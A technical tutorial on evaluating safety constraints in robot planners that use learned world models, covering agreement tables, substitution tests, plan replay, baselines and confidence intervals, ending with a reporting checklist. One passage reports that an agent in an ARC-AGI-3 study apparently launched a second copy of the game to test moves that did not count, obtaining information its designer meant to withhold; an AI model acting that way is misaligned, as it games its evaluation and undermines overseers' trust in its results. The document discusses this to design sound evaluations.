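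None of these methods can calibrate a violation test for a hazard when nobody can tell, even after the run, whether the robot violated the constraint. UNISafe comes close to this situation. Its threshold is meant to detect situations unlike the training data, but UNISafe had no labelled examples of such situations, which the paper describes as "by definition, not accessible". It therefore applied conformal prediction only to familiar trajectories, which limits how often the filter raises an alarm about a familiar trajectory but not how many dangerous situations it misses. A filter that raised an alarm on a random 5% of all trajectories would satisfy the same kind of guarantee at the 5% level and miss 95% of the dangerous ones.

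## How can an evaluation separate predicted from real violations?

An evaluation can separate the predicted and real violation rates by pairing each prediction with the outcome of the same plan over the same steps. Researchers who saved the robot's true positions can calculate real clearances after the runs, but they cannot recover predictions that the planner never stored.

### Before the first episode

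The researcher starts by writing the constraint as a formula in terms of the true state. This requires deciding which part of the robot the constraint covers, what clearance is a violation, and whether violations are counted per step, plan or episode. For the disc, an episode violates the constraint if the clearance $h$ falls below zero at any time, regardless of the planner's margin.

The planner's settings also have to be final at this stage. If a researcher tries five margins on the test layouts and publishes only the safest result, the published violation rate will be too low on average, because this is the same kind of selection as a planner picking the plan with the best forecast. Tuning therefore needs its own seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's random choices, such as the layout and the starting position. In *Search or Scoring?*, a study of why planners with visual world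 models fail, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote down their predictions before measuring and fixed a decision rule before testing it on 960 new episodes.

The independent check then calculates the clearance from the simulator's true state, preferably at every physics step, since a control step often spans several of those. Suppose the robot's speed never exceeds $v$, and two checks a time $\Delta t$ apart give clearances $h_1$ and $h_2$ from a fixed hazard. Between the checks, the clearance cannot have been lower than

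$$\frac{h_1+h_2-v\,\Delta t}{2}.$$

Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s and has 3 cm of clearance at two consecutive checks. If the checks are 0.1 s apart, the lower limit on clearance between them is −2 cm, so the robot may have entered the disc between checks. If they are 0.01 s apart, the limit is +2.5 cm and the robot stayed outside. The researcher can mark as unresolved any interval that has a negative limit and no recorded violation.

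### What to log, and who may read it

For every plan, the log should include the planned actions, the predicted clearance at each step, and whether the search found a feasible plan. Younger's optimizer reports the search result as one of three labels: certified, settled on a plan that breaks the constraint, or out of iterations. The check adds the actions that reached the simulator and the real clearance at each step. Clearances are more useful than a yes or no for whether the plan broke the constraint. If a plan with a predicted clearance of 1 cm ends 1 cm inside the disc, the model was off by 2 cm. If the predicted clearance was 40 cm, something more serious went wrong, but a yes-or-no log would record both plans the same way.

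*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a working example of such logging. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games whose rules the player has to discover. In Rodionov's system, a language model writes the rules as a Python program and uses it to plan. A plan executor then runs the planned actions in both the program and the real game. After each step that does not end the attempt, it compares the predicted frame with the observed one. At the first difference, it stops and saves a record of the mismatch.

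An evaluation of a robot would have to change parts of this design. The game's frames are grids of characters that either match or don't, but a robot's predicted position is always slightly off, so the log should store the size of the error. The executor also stops at the first mismatch so that the language model can correct its program. In an evaluation, this would cut short the episodes in which the program's predictions were wrong, and it would change the planner in the middle of the test. Finally, Rodionov's agent could send moves to the game without using the executor, so the log should be kept at the simulator's interface, where it would record every action.

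The planner must not receive the check's output, because the test would then measure a planner that reacts to real violations. Rodionov's audits show how an agent can obtain information that its designer meant to withhold. In one early run, the agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, which would have let it try moves that did not count. The current version rejects a second copy. An ordinary sampling planner cannot start programs, but it can receive this information by accident, for example if the observation includes the simulator's cost signal.

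An evaluation also needs a rule, set in advance, for handling crashed runs. Rodionov does not restart interrupted games, because games in which the agent struggles take longer and are therefore more likely to be interrupted. Restarting them would discard some of the low scores. If a robot simulator crashes during hard contacts, dropping the crashed episodes would cause the same bias.

### The agreement table

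In an invented example, a researcher runs 200 episodes, and the robot executes one plan from start to finish in each.

| | Real violation | No real violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted safe | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Predicted unsafe | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

The predicted violation rate is 5% and the real one is 9%. The model predicted only 6 of the 18 real violations, fewer than the half or so that the two rates alone might suggest. The predictions were still informative, since 60% of the plans predicted to be unsafe led to a violation, compared with 6.3% of those predicted to be safe. The planner executed the four false-alarm plans anyway, presumably because it had no better one, so the false-alarm rate among the plans it rejected could be quite different.

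The predicted and real violation rates can match even when the model is wrong about which episodes contain violations. Suppose that, out of 200 episodes, the model predicts a violation in 18 and the robot violates the constraint in 18 others. Both rates are 9%, but every predicted violation is a false alarm and the model misses every real one. If the predictions were unrelated to the outcomes, the two groups of 18 would share 1.6 episodes on average ($18\times18/200$). The overlap has to be well above that number for the predictions to count as useful.

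McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two rates measured on the same cases, uses only the cases where the two results differ. The table has 16 of these, 12 missed violations and 4 false alarms. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 8% of the time, so even the gap between 5% and 9% could be due to chance. In the example of complete disagreement, the split is 18 to 18, and the test shows no difference between the rates. Because the test compares only the totals, a researcher still has to publish the table.

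If the planner replans, the rows should be plans rather than episodes, compared only over the steps that the robot executed.

### Substituting the true dynamics or the true constraint

The agreement table shows how many forecasts were wrong, but not which part of the system caused the errors. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that treating the model and the planner as one thing obscures where failures originate, and notes that researchers can locate the source by swapping different dynamics into the same planner.

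To continue the example, suppose that the model predicts the robot's position and a second network estimates the clearance from that position. The researcher repeats the 200 episodes with the simulator's dynamics in place of the model's, then with the exact clearance formula in place of the network, then with both. The search, its number of samples and the seeds stay the same. These are the invented numbers of real violations:

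| | Learned constraint test | True constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics | 18 | 8 |
| True dynamics | 12 | 4 |

True dynamics alone prevent $18-12=6$ violations, or 3% of episodes. The true constraint alone prevents $18-8=10$, or 5%. If the effects simply added up, both together would prevent 16 and leave 2. They actually prevent 14 and leave 4, so the interaction is

$$4-12-8+18=2$$

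violations, or 1% of episodes. The simplest explanation is that two of the violations required both errors, so correcting either one was enough to prevent them. The interaction also means that the effect of each substitution depends on the other. True dynamics prevent 6 violations with the learned test but only 4 with the true one.

In this example, improving the constraint test would help more than improving the dynamics. The interaction is too small to distinguish from chance, which would give it a standard deviation of about 6 violations if the four sets of runs were independent.

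With a latent world model, the cell that combines learned dynamics with the true constraint is hard to fill. The exact formula requires a position, which can be obtained from a predicted latent state only through a readout, so the results will include the readout's errors. To fill the cell with true dynamics and a learned test, the researcher can run the candidate actions in the simulator, encode the resulting images and apply the test to them. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues compared exact and learned states for TierCEM, but they replaced the dynamics and the constraint test together, which fills only two of the four cells.

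### What the last four violations may reflect

A planner with true dynamics and a true constraint can still fail because its search missed every safe plan, its horizon was too short, or its penalty for a violation was too small. It may also start from a wrong estimate of the robot's position, or its commands may not take full effect. The robot planner with "oracle dynamics" in *EMPIRIC* (2026), for instance, received the correct mechanisms and parameters but neither a perfect state estimate nor a perfect controller. In some episodes the robot may start too close to the disc, and moving too fast, to avoid it.

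Published substitution tests have mostly measured whether the planner reaches a goal. They suggest that correcting the dynamics can remove anywhere from almost none to all of the failures. In *Modeling What Changes* (2026), the planner had to push an object to a target. It solved every episode with the true simulator and none with either of two learned models, one of which predicted 5 to 10 cm of motion without any contact.

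Gao, Han and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Gao and colleagues who studied tree planners) found nearly the opposite in *IMWM*. They replaced the learned predictor with the true dynamics and kept the encoder, the cost and the search budget. Success at moving a cube rose only from 66.2% to 76.8%, and success at navigating between two rooms fell from 87.7% to 85.5%. In 127 of the 139 cube episodes that still failed, at both of the moments they logged, the batch contained no action sequence that would have reached the goal. Better predictions could not have helped there, because the search had no successful sequence to choose. A similar log for a constraint would record whether any candidate was truly safe.

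A short horizon can have a similar effect. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports results for a planner that looked five steps ahead and used the real simulator as a perfect predictor. Over sixteen robot-arm tasks, it succeeded in 92% of episodes when its target lay five steps ahead and 41% when it lay twenty steps ahead. Only the distance to the target changed between these two results. Comparisons with the planner that used a learned model are harder to interpret, because the simulator planner also scored plans by true distances instead of distances in latent space.

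### Replaying whole plans

Replay shows how a plan would have turned out if the planner had not replanned. The researcher saves the simulator's full state at the moment of a decision, executes one plan to its last step without replanning, and records the clearance reached. The researcher can then restore the saved state and execute a rejected plan from the same start. Alrasheed and colleagues checked their restoration by replaying the same actions from the same saved state. If two such runs end 5 mm apart, replay cannot measure prediction errors smaller than that.

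A researcher can estimate the false-alarm rate, the share of safe plans that the planner rejects, by replaying samples of rejected and accepted plans and weighting the results by group size. Suppose the planner considers 500 plans, of which 100 pass its test and 400 are predicted to enter the disc. The researcher replays 40 from each group and finds that 14 of the rejected plans and 36 of the accepted plans are safe. Each replayed rejection represents ten plans and each replayed pass represents two and a half, so the planner rejected about 140 safe plans and accepted about 90, a false-alarm rate of about 61%. Without the weights, the rate would appear to be 14 out of 50, or 28%. Plans rejected only for entering the margin belong in a separate group, since the model did not predict a violation for them.

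Replay also measures the selection effect directly. Let $\hat h$ be a plan's lowest predicted clearance and $h$ the lowest clearance reached in replay. Over many decisions, the researcher calculates

$$\operatorname{mean}(\hat h-h)_{\text{chosen plans}}-\operatorname{mean}(\hat h-h)_{\text{random plans from the same batches}} .$$

If the model overestimates clearance by 9 cm for the chosen plans and by 2 cm for random ones, selection has added 7 cm to the overestimate. The batches of candidate plans should come from several rounds of the search, because the candidates in the last round already reflect earlier selection.

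Jia and colleagues ran a large replay of this kind for goal-reaching. On 64 PushT tasks, they recorded 900 of the 9,000 candidates that the cross-entropy method evaluated for each plan. They executed all 900, including the rejected ones, for two versions of the method, for a total of 115,200 runs. With the standard version, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost solved 44 tasks. Only 47 tasks had any successful candidate among the 900, so the planner chose almost as well as its recorded candidates allowed.

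They then computed the planner's predicted cost for a plan that was known to work. In 17 of the 20 failures, this plan had a lower predicted cost than all 900 candidates, so the planner would have chosen it if the search had found it. A researcher can check a constraint in the same way, by applying the planner's constraint test to a known safe plan for each episode that ended in a violation. If the plan passes, the search probably missed it; otherwise, the model or the constraint test is at fault.

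On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the model's predictions were at fault. When Jia and colleagues applied the cost to the images that the simulator reached, it separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94. When they applied it to the model's predictions of the same outcomes, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. This comparison required replay because it uses the real outcomes of plans that the robot would otherwise never have executed.

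Which decisions an evaluation replays limits what it can show. *PhyLatent* (2026) restores the simulator to the moment of a bad decision and compares the predicted cost of each candidate plan with its actual cost when run in the simulator. It does this for three cases, all from failed episodes, which can show how a wrong prediction leads to a bad decision but not how often this happens. Estimating the rate requires sampling decisions at random from all episodes, with extra decisions from near the hazard if violations are rare.

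Replay tests plans, not the robot's normal behaviour, so evaluators still have to measure the real violation rate in ordinary episodes. Replay is also largely confined to simulators, since nobody can restore the full state of a physical robot and its surroundings.

### The same episodes with a real hazard

A silent check on an empty floor cannot measure the effect of the hazard itself. To measure it, the researcher can run the same episodes in two simulators, one without the hazard and one where the hazard is a solid object that appears in the observations. Both use the same planner, model and constraint.

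Episodes with the same seed can still differ, because adding an object can shift the simulator's sequence of random numbers and so move every other object. The researcher should therefore give the hazard its own random-number generator and compare the two layouts before the runs begin.

The two simulators also need a common definition of a violation. A point robot cannot enter a solid disc, so its clearance never falls below zero, and a test for negative clearance would find no violations however often the robot hit the disc. One solution is to count any approach to within a millimetre of the edge as a violation in both simulators.

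Suppose the robot reaches the edge in 18 of 200 episodes on the empty floor and in 30 with the solid disc. The impact cannot explain the 12 additional episodes, because the same actions move the robot in the same way in both simulators until it first touches the disc. Apart from chance, the difference must come from the observations. For example, the encoder may handle images of an unfamiliar object badly. The impact does affect later results, such as repeated contacts, lost time and whether the robot reaches its goal. A third simulator, with a disc that is visible but not solid, would separate the effects of the observations and the impact on these results.

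Small changes in an image can alter which plan the search picks, so paired episodes diverge even if the hazard has no systematic effect. The researcher can find out how much of the difference is due to chance by running the empty simulator twice, with different random numbers for the planner, and counting how many outcomes change.

### A planner with no constraint

Any planner looks safe if the hazard is rarely on the robot's route, so the baseline is the same planner run on the same seeds with the constraint switched off. If the robot enters the hazard disc in 9% of episodes with the constraint on, the constraint prevented 10% of the violations when the baseline rate is 10%, and 85% when the baseline rate is 60%.

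In Roldan Sanchez and colleagues' PushT experiment with compatible constraints, the obstacle violation rate was 12.0% without constraints and 9.6% with TierCEM, so TierCEM prevented only a fifth of the violations. A reader who saw just the 9.6% might credit TierCEM with keeping the robot out of the obstacle more than 90% of the time.

To make every episode test the constraint, the researcher can first run the unconstrained planner and then place the hazard disc on its route, using a rule fixed in advance. The resulting violation rate applies to situations in which the hazard is in the way. It will usually be higher than the rate for randomly placed hazards, so the two rates should be reported in separate columns.

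A robot can also avoid violations by doing nothing. In a simple navigation task where the constraints conflicted with the goal, one baseline tested by Roldan Sanchez and colleagues broke no constraint in 20 runs but never reached the goal. The JEPA-Shield paper makes such behaviour visible by sorting each parking run into one of three outcomes. A run is unsafe if it includes a collision, leaves the workspace or folds the trailer against the lorry. It is a success if it has no violation and ends within 0.8 m and 15° of the target. Anything else is a safe failure. In the car setting, the full method had no unsafe runs and 15.6% safe failures.

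Random actions can also be a useful baseline for judging improvement. *Modeling What Changes* reports that success rose from zero to 23% after one of its learned models was repaired, but this was not significantly different from the 15% achieved by random actions.

### How many episodes are enough?

A violation rate from a limited number of episodes needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for rare events. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent episodes, its limits are

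$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. The 18 violations in 200 episodes give an interval from 5.8% to 13.8%. The 60% of correct warnings rests on only ten plans, so its interval runs from 31% to 83%. For Younger's widest margin on the first navigation task, where 7% of 30 episodes ended in a violation, the interval is from 2% to 21%.

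Comparisons between planners are more precise if every planner runs on the same seeds. Younger's seeds fix the layout, the starting state and the planners' own random numbers. The gain in precision depends on how often the outcomes agree. Suppose all 12 violations with true dynamics in the substitution test occur in episodes that also had one of the original 18 violations. Then six episodes differ, all in the same direction, and by McNemar's test, chance would produce a split at least this one-sided 3% of the time. If only 5 of the 12 occur in those episodes, 13 episodes differ in one direction and 7 in the other, and the probability is 26%. The totals are 18 and 12 in both cases, so readers need the paired outcomes to judge the difference.

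Many comparisons will produce some apparent successes by chance. Younger compared his planner's violation rate with those of two samplers at five margins on two tasks, 20 comparisons in all, and one interval excluded zero. If all the planners were equally safe, one in 20 intervals at 95% confidence would exclude zero on average. His pooled comparison with the MPPI sampler is more informative. Across 240 pairs, his planner's violation rate was 3.8 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.0 points lower to 1.5 points higher.

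When a planner has no violations at all, a simpler calculation gives the upper limit. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ clean episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. It gives the limit of about 1% for the 288 clean trials that Kim and colleagues ran with JEPA-Shield, provided the trials were independent and alike. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean episodes, and a single violation along the way would raise the requirement to about 4,700.

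The trials covered three parking settings, and the violation rate may differ between them. The limit of 1% still holds for the average rate over the three, because unequal rates make a record with no violations less likely than equal rates with the same average. For a single setting, such as the lorry with a trailer, there are 96 runs with no violations, which gives a limit of about 3%.

Dependence between episodes is a more serious problem. Suppose 200 episodes use only 10 layouts, 20 episodes for each, and outcomes on the same layout have a correlation of 0.5. In general, $n$ episodes in groups of $m$ with correlation $\rho$ carry about as much information as

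$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here that is 19 episodes, so a clean record would allow a true rate of about 16% instead of 1.5%. Treating each time step as a separate trial is the extreme case of this mistake.

Alrasheed and colleagues account for dependence by resampling whole tasks rather than single episodes. In one of their experiments, a world model chose among actions proposed by a robot policy, which raised success on 16 tasks by 12 percentage points. Resampling tasks gave an interval of 4 to 22 points, because some tasks improved greatly and others not at all. The equivalent for a hazard is to resample whole layouts, and to use a limited number of episodes on new layouts rather than on repeats of old ones.

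### A reporting checklist

A report on predicted and real violations should state:

- the constraint's formula, the unit of counting and how often the independent check ran;
- the planner's margin, its horizon and the number of steps it executes before replanning;
- which seeds served for tuning and which for the test;
- the full agreement table, with the errors in predicted clearance;
- how often the search found no feasible plan;
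- real violations and task success, next to those of the same planner without the constraint;
- for substitution tests, everything that changed besides the part replaced;
- for replays, how the researcher sampled the decisions and the rejected plans;
- intervals, paired outcomes and the number of separate layouts;
- every crashed or excluded episode, with the reason.
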